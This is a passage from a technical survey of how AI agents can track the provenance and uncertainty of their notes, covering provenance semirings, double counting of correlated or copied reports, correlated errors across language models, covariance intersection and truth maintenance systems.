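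Shi and colleagues tested LProp on four sets of questions with two models, and it had the highest AUROC in all eight settings. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative, and it answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.7%. SAUP and UProp had AUROCs of only 0.51 and 0.46 on StrategyQA with the same model, so their earlier gains did not carry over. The comparison favours LProp somewhat, because its network trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions in each setting. SAUP and UProp cannot revise an answer, so they were given one extra round of reflection.

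A further experiment changed what the first agent hands over. On BoolQ, 291 of the 1,000 initial answers were wrong.

| Handed over | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and hidden states | 182 | 51 | 840 |
| Probabilities only | 144 | 72 | 781 |
| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 169 | 53 | 825 |

The results show that the reasons behind an answer help with revising it, and that a short text summary preserves most of those reasons. The full version finished 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points ahead of the summary across the four sets of questions. The results do not directly test the argument about alternatives, because the version with only probabilities still lists all the alternatives, and on a yes-or-no question one number determines the whole list.

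For an agent's store of notes, text is probably the better choice despite this gap. People can read and check it, and other models can use it. LProp needs access to hidden states, which companies rarely provide for their strongest models, and its records may not work with a different model. It also cannot switch to an answer that wasn't on the original list. On HotpotQA, where the first agent generated its own candidate answers, LProp corrected only 21 of 267 wrong answers.

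### Ranking errors is different from estimating their probability

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A system that gives 0.99 to every correct claim and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its numbers are useless as probabilities. If 70% of the claims in a store are correct, a system that gives every claim 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies, but its AUROC is 0.5. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that methods whose confidence matches average accuracy are often poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to a single question.

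SAUP and UProp do not produce probabilities. PropUQ-MAS does, but its experiments measure only how well the scores separate right from wrong answers. Shi and colleagues measured the accuracy of probabilities for a separate part of their system, which estimates the risk that a fixed answer is wrong. They first adjusted its output, and that of competing methods, on 103 to 123 labelled examples per setting. The mean squared error of the probabilities was then 0.153 on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.168 for the best competing method, but differed little on StrategyQA. Their tests of handovers measured only ranking and accuracy.

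All these signals can also miss a mistake that a model makes consistently. If five new answers repeat the same false claim, the claim looks safe, and an entailment judge that makes the same mistake will approve it in every run. Conformal filtering handles this best because it uses human labels to measure how often apparently safe claims are wrong, and tightens the threshold accordingly. With a poor risk score, the filter deletes more claims, but the guarantee still holds.

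An agent needs only a good ranking to decide which notes to recheck first. Multiplying probabilities along a chain requires them to be calibrated, because small errors compound. If each step is 95% reliable but the agent scores it at 99%, it will give the result of 20 independent steps a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.36.

Labels can correct this, but it takes many. Suppose people check 100 steps and find two wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the reliability of a step runs from about 0.93 to 0.998, so the probability that 20 independent steps are all correct could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.95. With 20 errors in 1,000 checked steps, the range narrows to between 0.54 and 0.78.

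## Combining derivations that share premises

c3 received a value of 0.882 instead of 0.90 because both of its premises can rest on the trial report. Better scores for single steps would not fix this error. The "intensional" method avoids it by keeping an expression for each claim, and database researchers have developed an algebra for these expressions.

### An algebra for derivations

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, noticed that four kinds of database perform similar calculations. One counts copies of each row, another attaches conditions to uncertain rows, a third attaches random events to them, and the last lists the input rows behind each result. All four combine these annotations in one way when a result needs several rows together, which Green and colleagues write as multiplication, and in another way when different rows can each produce the result,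 which they write as addition.

For this to work, the annotations must form a commutative semiring. That is a set with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1, which obey these laws:

- The order and grouping of terms make no difference to a sum or a product.
- a + 0 = a, and a · 1 = a.
- a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c.
- a · 0 = 0.

In a derivation graph, 0 means "no support" and 1 means "needs no support". The laws do not require subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that certain standard identities of database queries hold if and only if the annotations obey these laws. One identity is that joining tables in a different order doesn't change the result. This property meets the requirement that an agent can process its notes in any order.

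The drug example needs one symbol for each root:

- c1 = A + B
- c2 = A
- c3 = c1 · c2 = (A + B) · A = A² + AB
- c4 = c3 · B = (A + B) · A · B = A²B + AB²

Each term describes one derivation. In A²B, the trial report supports both c1 and c2, and the registry supports only the last step. In AB², the registry also supports c1.

### One expression, many readings

The same expressions answer different questions, depending on the values that replace A and B and on the meaning of the two operations.

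| Reading | + | · | c1 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, both roots hold | or | and | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes or no, only A holds | or | and | yes | yes | no |
| Number of derivations | add | multiply | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Support sets | list both | merge | {A}, {B} | {A} | {A, B} |
| Max-min | maximum | minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Max-times | maximum | multiply | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.648 |
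| Events, then probability | or | and | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

For support sets, the calculation drops any set that contains another. The two terms of c3 give {A} and {A, B}, and the second is redundant because A alone is enough. Truth maintenance systems, which record reasons so that a program can withdraw conclusions, store similar lists as labels.

Max-min combines Pollock's two rules. Max-times finds the most probable single derivation. For c4, that derivation is A²B, with a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. This value is too low because max-times counts the trial report's risk twice.

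The algebra also records how premises combine to support a result, which an ordinary list of citations leaves out. Earlier database work recorded only the set of inputs that contributed to a result, which would be {A, B} for c1, c3 and c4. If the registry failed, that record could not show that c3 survives and c4 does not. Green and colleagues make the same criticism using two query results with the expressions 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Both have the inputs r and s, but the first can be derived without s and the second without r.

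A system can work out the expression once and evaluate it later in any commutative semiring. The expression contains only sums and products, and simplifying it uses only laws that every commutative semiring obeys, so replacing the symbols with values afterward gives the same result as calculating with those values from the start. For example, if a table contains row r five times and row s once, a result with the expression 2r² + rs appears 2 × 5² + 5 × 1 = 55 times, which matches a direct count.

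### Why probabilities need more care

Ordinary addition and multiplication also form a semiring, but applied to probabilities they give c4 a value of (0.9 + 0.8) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.224, which is too large to be a probability. Adding the probabilities of A and B double-counts the cases where both hold, and multiplying by 0.9 a second time treats the trial report as two independent reports.

The method in the last row of the table avoids both mistakes by combining events before computing a probability. "A and A" is the same event as A, so c4 reduces to "A and B", and the system then computes the probability of that event. This last step takes the most computation.

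According to *Minimally Factorizing the Provenance of Self-join Free Conjunctive Queries* (2021), two parts of an expression can be combined using the simple rules for independent events if they have no root in common. An expression in which every root appears only once is therefore easy to evaluate. The running example qualifies after simplification, since c3 becomes A and c4 becomes "A and B".

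Some expressions have no such form. Suppose a claim needs any two of three trials, each sound with a probability of 0.9. Its expression is AB + AC + BC. Treating the three pairs as independent gives 1 − 0.19³ = 0.993, which is too high. The correct value comes from splitting on one trial:

- If A is sound (0.9), the claim needs B or C, which has a probability of 0.99.
- If A is unsound (0.1), it needs both B and C, which has a probability of 0.81.

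The total is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972. Each further split can double the number of cases.

No known method avoids this growth in general, because computing the exact probability is #P-hard. That means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Even simple queries can be this hard. Suppose a database holds trials, registries and links between them, each correct with its own independent probability. According to *Tractable Lineages on Treelike Instances* (2016), computing the probability that some sound trial has a correct link to some sound registry is #P-hard. *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures* proves that for every query of this kind, which asks for several conditions to hold together, the exact computation either takes polynomial time or is #P-hard.

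This is a worst case over large databases. A claim that rests on five roots has only 32 combinations to check, however many notes the agent has. The difficulty arises when many roots recombine in many ways, as they might in a long literature review.

For those claims, an agent can approximate:

- **Sampling.** Draw the roots at random many times, as ARES does, and count how often each claim has support. For c4, 10,000 runs give an estimate within about 0.01 of 0.72 in 95% of cases. Plain sampling is poor for very improbable claims, which may never appear in the sample.
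- **Bounds.** The most probable support set, counting each root once, gives a value that is never too high. Adding the probabilities of all the support sets gives one that is never too low, though it may exceed 1.
- **Dissociation.** Treat each repeat of a root as a new, independent root. This gives 0.882 for c3 and 0.993 for the claim about three trials, so it is the old shortcut used on purpose. The direction of the error is predictable as long as no root counts against a claim: repeats joined by "and" make the result too low, and repeats joined by "or" make it too high.

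Some problems have faster sampling methods that keep the error small relative to the answer. *Approximating Queries on Probabilistic Graphs* (2023) gives one for the probability that a working route connects two points in a directed graph without loops. This problem matches a derivation graph in which every step has a single premise. The paper also shows that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for some other queries about routes.

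### Adding the model's own steps

So far the roots carry all the uncertainty. To include the model's reasoning, the agent can give each inference step a symbol of its own. Let s be the step from c1 and c2 to c3, and t the step from c3 and B to c4. Then

c4 = (A + B) · A · B · s · t.

If both steps have a reliability of 0.95 and fail independently, the support probability of c4 falls from 0.72 to 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.65. The support probability of c3 falls from 0.90 to 0.855.

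Steps that tend to fail together can share a symbol. Suppose the only risk in both steps is that the model misunderstands how doses work, with a probability of 0.05. A single symbol m then replaces s and t, and the value for c4 is 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684. If someone later discovers the misunderstanding, setting m to 0 identifies every claim that depended on m. A shared symbol can also represent a fault common to two documents, but estimating how often sources err together is a separate problem.

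Fallible steps can also make the registry relevant to c3, whose support depended only on A when all steps were certain. If the step from the trial report to c1 has a reliability of 0.95 and all other steps are certain, c3 has a support probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 without the registry. Adding the registry as a second route to c1 raises this to 0.9 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.891.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) relies on the same conditions. Its method breaks a claim about an agent's work into smaller claims that must all be true, and multiplies their probabilities. The product is correct if the smaller claims are independent given the agent's record and together mean the same as the original claim. A model that writes the breakdown may not preserve that meaning.

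### Derivations that run in a circle

A single chain of reasoning cannot be circular, because, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out, each step can use only the prompt and the steps before it. But an agent that keeps revising its notes can create a circle. Suppose it rereads c3, "a higher dose would lower it further", and records it as another reason for c2, "the effect grows with dose". The expressions become

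c2 = A + c3 and c3 = (A + B) · c2.

The usual way to solve them is to start with every derived claim at 0 and recalculate until nothing changes. c2 settles at once with yes-or-no values, max-min or max-times, and its number remains 0.90. Counting derivations gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without end, because every trip around the circle counts as a new derivation.

Treating the two reasons for c2 as independent has a subtler fault, which is that the agent becomes almost certain of c2 without any new evidence. Each round sets the value of c2 to 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.98 × c2), so repeated rounds raise it from 0.90 to 0.998. This way of combining numbers isn't a semiring because it breaks the distributive law, a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c.

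Circular derivations are harmless in an absorptive semiring, where 1 + a = 1 for every a. A derivation that goes around a circle only adds requirements to one the agent already has, so it doesn't change the sum. According to *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (2021), every distributive lattice is absorptive. This includes yes-or-no values, max-min, minimal support sets and events. Max-times is also absorptive, as long as no value exceeds 1.

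*Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) defines a wider class. A semiring is p-stable if, for every element u,

1 + u + u² + … + u^p = 1 + u + u² + … + u^(p+1).

Absorptive semirings are the case p = 0. In a p-stable semiring the recalculation always ends, and Im, Moseley and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Convergence of the Iterative Evaluation of Datalogo Programs*, prove that the number of rounds grows only polynomially. *On the Convergence Rate of Linear Datalogo over Stable Semirings* (2023) notes that every semiring that is not stable has a recursive program with just one variable for which the recalculation never ends.

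Even in a suitable semiring, the agent has to restart from 0 when a root fails. If the trial report is found to be unsound, the expressions reduce to c2 = B · c2. If the agent starts from 0, it correctly finds no support for c2. If it starts from the old value of "yes", it gets "yes" again, because the two notes continue to support each other.

### Claims about what is absent

In the expressions above, a new root can add support but never remove it, so they do not suit a claim such as "no patient in the registry had a serious side effect", which a single new record can refute.

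Erich Grädel and Val Tannen extended the algebra to cover negation. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes how this extension gives each record two symbols, one for having a property and one for lacking it. The claim about side effects is then the product of the "lacking" symbols of all the patients. A false claim has the value 0, which doesn't show why it is false, but the system can evaluate the claim's negation instead and return the record that refutes the claim.

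The method needs a complete list of records, so it can support a claim about one registry but not the claim that "no study has found harm". Claims about every record are also less reliable when a model labels the records, because the small doubts about each label add up, as in the paradox of the preface.

### Attempts with language models

The most successful applications use models for narrow judgements and ordinary software to combine them. Lee and colleagues built Evergreen to check claims in model-written summaries of thousands of restaurant reviews or customer-support conversations. One model translates each claim into a database query. Another then checks each review for something simple, such as a complaint about the service, and the software counts the results.

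On 32 claims, half of them unsupported, Evergreen detected the unsupported ones with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that were flagged. The best alternative, a model that writes and runs its own checking code, scored 0.83. The accuracy of Evergreen's citations depended more on model quality. With Claude Opus 4.6, 94% of the cited items had the property attributed to them, but only 82% did with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

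To save money, Evergreen stops as soon as it has enough evidence, so it returns only one term of the expression. One term is enough to check a claim once, but in an agent's notes, keeping only one would be like recording c1 as A and omitting B. If the trial report then failed, c1 would appear to have no support.

Other systems use other parts of the algebra. *OrLog* (2026) has a model estimate the probability that a search result meets each condition of a query. It then passes these estimates to ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false conditions that satisfy the query. *Data Flow Control* (2026) uses provenance expressions to enforce rules about what data an agent may use, but leaves recursive queries for later work.

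*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter design in which expressions cover only certified facts and what follows from them by fixed rules. A model's suggestion remains a hypothesis until it passes an independent check. The design distinguishes a passage stating a fact from a model's judgment that it does. In the drug example, this would mean checking the trial report's wording before c2 could rest on it. The advantage is that software can verify a finished derivation in time proportional to its length. The design has been worked out only mathematically, so how much useful knowledge would pass the check is an open question.

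### Finding support by asking again

A database can track which rows it uses because it carries out each operation itself, but nobody can trace a model's reading of a document that way. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) therefore defines provenance by experiment. A set of sentences counts as provenance for an answer if the same model, given only those sentences and the same question, returns an equivalent answer. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

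The BLIP system first discards large blocks of text that seem irrelevant, then removes sentences in smaller groups, asking the model again each time. On three sets of questions about documents, the remaining text averaged 3% to 8% of the original. Finding this text cost little more than asking the original question.

Asking a model for its sources worked much worse. The sentences GPT-4o named reproduced its answer in about 74% of cases, and those Gemini 2 Flash named did so in 53%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. BLIP's sets reproduce the answer every time, but that is because the method keeps only sets that do.

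A minimal set resembles a support set, and BLIP can look for several of them, though it isn't guaranteed to find them all. But reproducing an answer is weaker than justifying it. A model asked when a paper appeared may return the right year from an unrelated entry in the reference list. If the task is to average 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce the answer. If the model can answer from its training alone, the minimal set can be empty. An empty set has the value 1 in the algebra, so the claim would seem to need no evidence.

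### Where a free-text step does not fit

The algebra assumes that adding premises to a set that already supports a conclusion doesn't change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding random sentences from the same document to a minimal set. The answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of cases on average, depending on the model, so the assumption failed in the other 6% to 12%.

A free-text step also doesn't show how it combined its premises. If the agent reads the trial report and the registry together and writes c1, the step could mean A + B, which gives 0.98, or A · B, which gives 0.72. The agent could test this by running the step again with each document alone. If it reaches c1 both times, A + B is a reasonable record. But a model may draw a conclusion from two weak studies together that it would not draw from either alone, or state it more firmly. A sum of separate derivations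 cannot express that.

Addition also requires the system to recognize when two derivations reach the same claim. An agent may write c1 once as "the drug lowers blood pressure" and once as "treated patients had lower readings", so the system can't rely on exact matching as a database does. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had a model mark repeated conclusions in reasoning traces before analysing them as graphs, and 10.8% of the statements belonged to a group of repeats. If the agent fails to merge such statements, it loses alternative support. Merging too freely is worse, because the agent can then treat a finding about one group of patients as a finding about all of them. The method in that study merges whole connected groups, so if the first statement matches the second and the second matches the third, all three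 become one claim. A series of small changes in wording could therefore lead the system to count support for a narrow claim as support for a broad one.

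## When agreement between outputs is new evidence

An agent can also gather support for a claim by asking more than once. For example, it might have three models read the trial report, and each might write a note that the drug's effect grows with dose. All three notes trace back to root A in the derivation graph, but the agent still has to decide how much support the second and third notes add.

### A ceiling on what repeats can add

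Suppose each reading of the trial report produces a correct note with probability 0.95, and readings fail independently. Claim c2 then has a support probability of 0.855 with one reading, 0.898 with two, and 0.8999 with three. No number of readings can raise it above 0.90, the probability that the report itself is sound.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, states the general rule as a "no-minting" principle. Let Θ be the fact in question, E the evidence, and Y any collection of reports derived from E alone. The reports then hold no more information about the fact than the evidence does:

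I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E, Y) = I(Θ; E) + I(Θ; Y | E) = I(Θ; E)

Here I is mutual information, which UProp uses to measure inherited uncertainty. The inequality holds because the reports and E together contain at least as much information about the fact as the reports alone. The term I(Θ; Y | E) is zero because the reports add no information about the fact once the evidence is known.

Language models can easily break the condition "from E alone", because what they learned in training can act as a second evidence root. Bara therefore ran the experiments on invented companies, which a model could not have learned about in training.

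The principle limits the total evidence, but a repeat can still add information. For example, a second summary of the trial may include dose data that the first left out. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" only if it adds no information to the reports the system already has. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many.

### Identical reports, different updates

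Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second report copies the first, the probability of the claim is 0.70. If the sources err independently, each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds become 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845.

The reports look the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both. Bara proves that this answer will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. Knowing the sources' accuracy doesn't help, because it is 70% in both cases. The proof quantifies a difficulty that Pollock raised with his example of two reports of an assassination in Fredonia.

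In ordinary text, different wording is poor evidence that reports are independent, although near-identical wording is good evidence of copying. Bara tested whether wording reveals shared sources, using sets of four reports that came from either one memo or four. A program replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, in matching or differing styles, and left the estimate unchanged. Software that groups similar texts then inferred 1.4 more sources on average when the styles differed, but only 0.04 more when the true number of memos rose from one to four. At every similarity threshold, the software either merged at least 85% of the same-style pairs from different memos or separated at least 85% of the different-style pairs from the same memo. The test was artificial, since replacing the text removed any link between wording and origin.

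### The effective number of reports

When the reports are numerical estimates, a simple formula covers the range between copies and independent evidence. Suppose several agents each work out the size of the drug's effect from the same trial report. Their figures contain the report's own error, with variance σ², which is the same for all of them. Each figure also contains a reading error of its own, with variance ν². Averaging m figures reduces only the reading errors, so the error variance of the average is

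σ² + ν²/m.

Let v = σ² + ν² be the error variance of a single figure, and let r = σ²/v be the share of it that comes from the report. This share is also the correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the average can then be written as v × [1 + r(m − 1)] / m. An average of n independent figures would have a variance of v/n, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

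n = m / [1 + r(m − 1)]

Each report counts in full when r is 0, and they all count as one report when r is 1. If r is 0.33, a set of 32 reports counts as 32 / 11.23, or about 2.85 independent reports. Adding more reports can never raise that total above 1/r, which is about 3.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the formula with a small language model that read short memos about invented companies and had to combine three figures in each memo to estimate quarterly revenue. The memos were somewhat inaccurate, so even a perfect reading left some error in the estimate.

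A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. When Bara combined the reports as if they were independent, the intervals contained the true value in 94.0% of cases with one report but only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. Treating the reports as independent narrowed the intervals as if each report came from a new memo, but the extra reports hardly improved the estimates.

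With 16 reports, the intervals contained the truth in 40.0% of cases when all the reports came from one memo and in 92.7% when each came from its own memo, so the number of reports was not itself the problem. When each report had its own memo, a method that took the reports' origins into account did no better.

For reports on a single memo, the formula with r at 0.33 kept coverage between 85% and 94%. Coverage still fell short because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. The reading errors had a correlation of 0.72, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. Going from one reading to 32 reduced the error variance of the average by 18%, while the formula predicted 65%.

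Counting this shared part of the reading errors raises r from 0.33 to 0.81, and most of the apparent benefit of repetition disappears:

| Reports on one memo | Effective number, independent reading errors (r = 0.33) | Effective number, measured correlation (r = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |

With this correction, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test the correction after the simpler version failed, but estimated the correlation on separate companies. The 0.72 figure comes from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic, so an agent would need to measure its own.

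### Counting each source once

A common way to prevent double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once, but this also discards any evidence that a second report from the same source adds.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured both effects. Each of their puzzles had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source ranged from 0, where they erred independently, to 1, where they were copies. The prompt included all the probabilities, so every puzzle had a correct answer. In half of the comparison, the prompt also included an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

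The table shows how much this instruction changed the error, measured as the mean squared difference from the correct probability. The third column is for an ideal reasoner that answers correctly without the instruction and follows it exactly when given it.

| Correlation within a source | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Change in error, ideal reasoner | Change in error, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
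|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | +0.023 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | +0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.030 |

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol behaved almost exactly like the ideal reasoner, and obeying it made their answers worse. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction helped it when the reports were close to copies and hurt it when they were not. GPT-6 Luna mostly repeated the starting probability and rarely followed the instruction correctly, yet its error fell by 0.014 at zero correlation because the instruction moved its answers towards the evidence. Checking whether a model obeys a counting rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule improves its answers.

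Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which stated that copies add nothing but that the value of separate reports from one source depends on how they arose. The note never raised the average error of any of these four models by more than 0.0002, but it reduced Haiku's error on pure copies by only 0.003.

Opus and Sol did so well partly because the prompt gave them the correlation as a number, which an agent reading real documents rarely has. When Shao and colleagues replaced the number with a verbal description and withheld related figures, the two models matched the exact answer on 319 and 435 of 998 puzzles, down from all 998.

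Mistakes about which records belong together can make a claim seem better or worse supported than it is. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, changed how records were grouped while keeping their content fixed. Wrongly splitting one source into several added 10 to 33 percentage points of support for a claim, and wrongly merging separate sources removed 9 to 32.

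### Several papers from one trial

Many medical papers report different results from the same trial, so they are neither copies nor independent. A trial's main paper may be followed by others on side effects, subgroups or long-term results. A later paper on the dose data from trial A would give the drug agent new information about that trial, but not evidence from a second one.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit et al., 2026) tested whether models account for this difference. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first received the main paper from the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

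When asked directly which paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 answered correctly all ten times in each of three cases. But when asked to weigh the evidence for the claim, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It correctly discounted exact repeats, where the duplication was obvious.

Labelling the papers by trial and asking GPT-5.5 to combine evidence trial by trial cut its error rate from four in five to zero in two further cases, and it still credited the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the mistake every time. With only a handful of cases, the experiment can establish that the gap exists but not how common it is. A correct derivation graph is evidently not enough if the agent then gives the documents to a model and lets it judge their combined weight.

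Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to use such labels. The training rewarded them for keeping their answer when a report relayed an earlier one and for changing it by the right amount when a new observation arrived. Compared with training on correct probabilities alone, this reduced the drift caused by eight relayed reports by about 90%. It also reduced the error in responding to new evidence by more than 40%, so the models had not simply learned to ignore new reports. The prompts stated where each report came from, which an agent would have to find out for itself.

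### Copied news

News stories often lack such labels. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies in other outlets and found one for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed content.

They then gave models false claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reports under different outlets' names instead of one report, Llama 3.2 went from accepting 6% of the false claims to 71%, and Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. A note that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

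Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly to the same note. It accepted 64% of the lies after one report and 76% after three copies, but none when the note identified the copies as coming from one source. It also rejected true claims when the note was included. Three copies from one source should count as much as one report, so the model apparently treated the note as a warning about the story.

Removing copies from the model's input avoids this problem. In a test with 15,084 real articles and some inserted claims, Metales and colleagues gave phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

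The method depends on finding nearly every copy. The text comparison detected 92% of lightly edited reprints, but at that rate the chance of detecting all ten copies of a story is only 0.92^10, or 43%. A missed copy looks like a separate source, so a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let through 57% of the copied lies. The comparison found none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checked whether the later article added names or numbers, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites. It caught only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

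### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking a different model avoids errors that only the first model makes, but not errors that both make. The weight of the second answer is its likelihood ratio given the first. In the earlier example, a "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability of the claim about dose from 0.30 to 0.63. A second "yes" from a model with the same record would raise it to 0.87 if the two models' errors were independent. But if, after the first model says "yes", the second also says "yes" 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 0.72.

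Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a harder set with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but agreement between them may become less useful for detecting the mistakes that remain.

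The effective-number formula depends on how often two models are wrong at the same time, which these percentages do not measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Hard questions that any model might get wrong explained only a small part of the shortfall.

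A majority vote can even do worse than its best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer. Some shared errors may also come from flawed questions, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out, so these measurements could overstate the problem somewhat.

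Showing the first answer to the second model makes agreement even less informative. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models answers from tools, users and other sources, some of them wrong. In twelve models from four families, they found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it might have made the same error itself. For example, a model that might have calculated 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, rather than 127, is more likely to accept 137 from a calculator. An agent that wants a second opinion should therefore get the second model's answer before showing it the first.

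### When the dependence is unknown

An agent often has no measured correlation to use. Even separate roots can share a hidden fault, for example if the trial and the hospital registry used the same badly calibrated blood-pressure monitor.

Engineers met this problem in networks of sensors that exchange estimates and may unknowingly return each other's data. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, combines two estimates x₁ and x₂ with error variances P₁ and P₂ as follows:

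1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω × x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/P₂]

The user chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to minimize the combined variance P. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the result is never overconfident, whatever the true correlation. This holds as long as P₁ and P₂ do not understate the errors of the original estimates.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent would give a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. For a single quantity, covariance intersection can do no better than keep the more precise estimate, much like Pollock's rule of taking the stronger of two arguments.

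Covariance intersection gains more when the estimates cover several quantities. Suppose one study measures the drug's average effect with variance 1 and the effect of dose with variance 4, and another study has these variances reversed. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 for each quantity. If the studies were known to be independent, each variance would be 0.8, but 1.6 for both is still better overall than either study alone.

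Claims that are simply true or false need a different calculation. In the drug example, root A fails with probability 0.1 and root B with probability 0.2. The support probabilities of c1, which needs either root, and c4, which needs both, depend on how often the roots fail together:

| How A and B fail | Probability that both fail | c1 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
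| Independently | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| With a correlation of 0.39 | 0.067 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Together as often as possible | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A correlation as high as the one between Kohli's models would remove more than half of what the registry adds to c1. It would also raise the value for c4, because roots that tend to fail together are also more likely to both hold. So no single assumption about dependence is safe for every claim. An agent that doesn't know how its sources are related can guarantee only 0.90 for c1 and 0.70 for c4, and these values come from opposite assumptions about dependence.

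## Withdrawing conclusions when a premise fails

The drug agent's roots have so far been uncertain, but neither has failed. Suppose the journal now retracts the trial report. The agent has to find every claim that rested on the report and work out which still have support. In the late 1970s Jon Doyle, a student at MIT, wrote a program module for this task and called it a truth maintenance system.

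### Doyle's truth maintenance system

A truth maintenance system is a module that records the reasons for a reasoning program's conclusions and works out which of those conclusions the program should currently believe. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) calls these reasons justifications. In the full version of 1979, each justification has an IN list and an OUT list, and it is satisfied when the program believes every claim on the IN list and none on the OUT list.

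A claim gets the label "in" if it has at least one satisfied justification and "out" otherwise. A claim that is out merely lacks a satisfied justification, so a claim and its negation can both be out.

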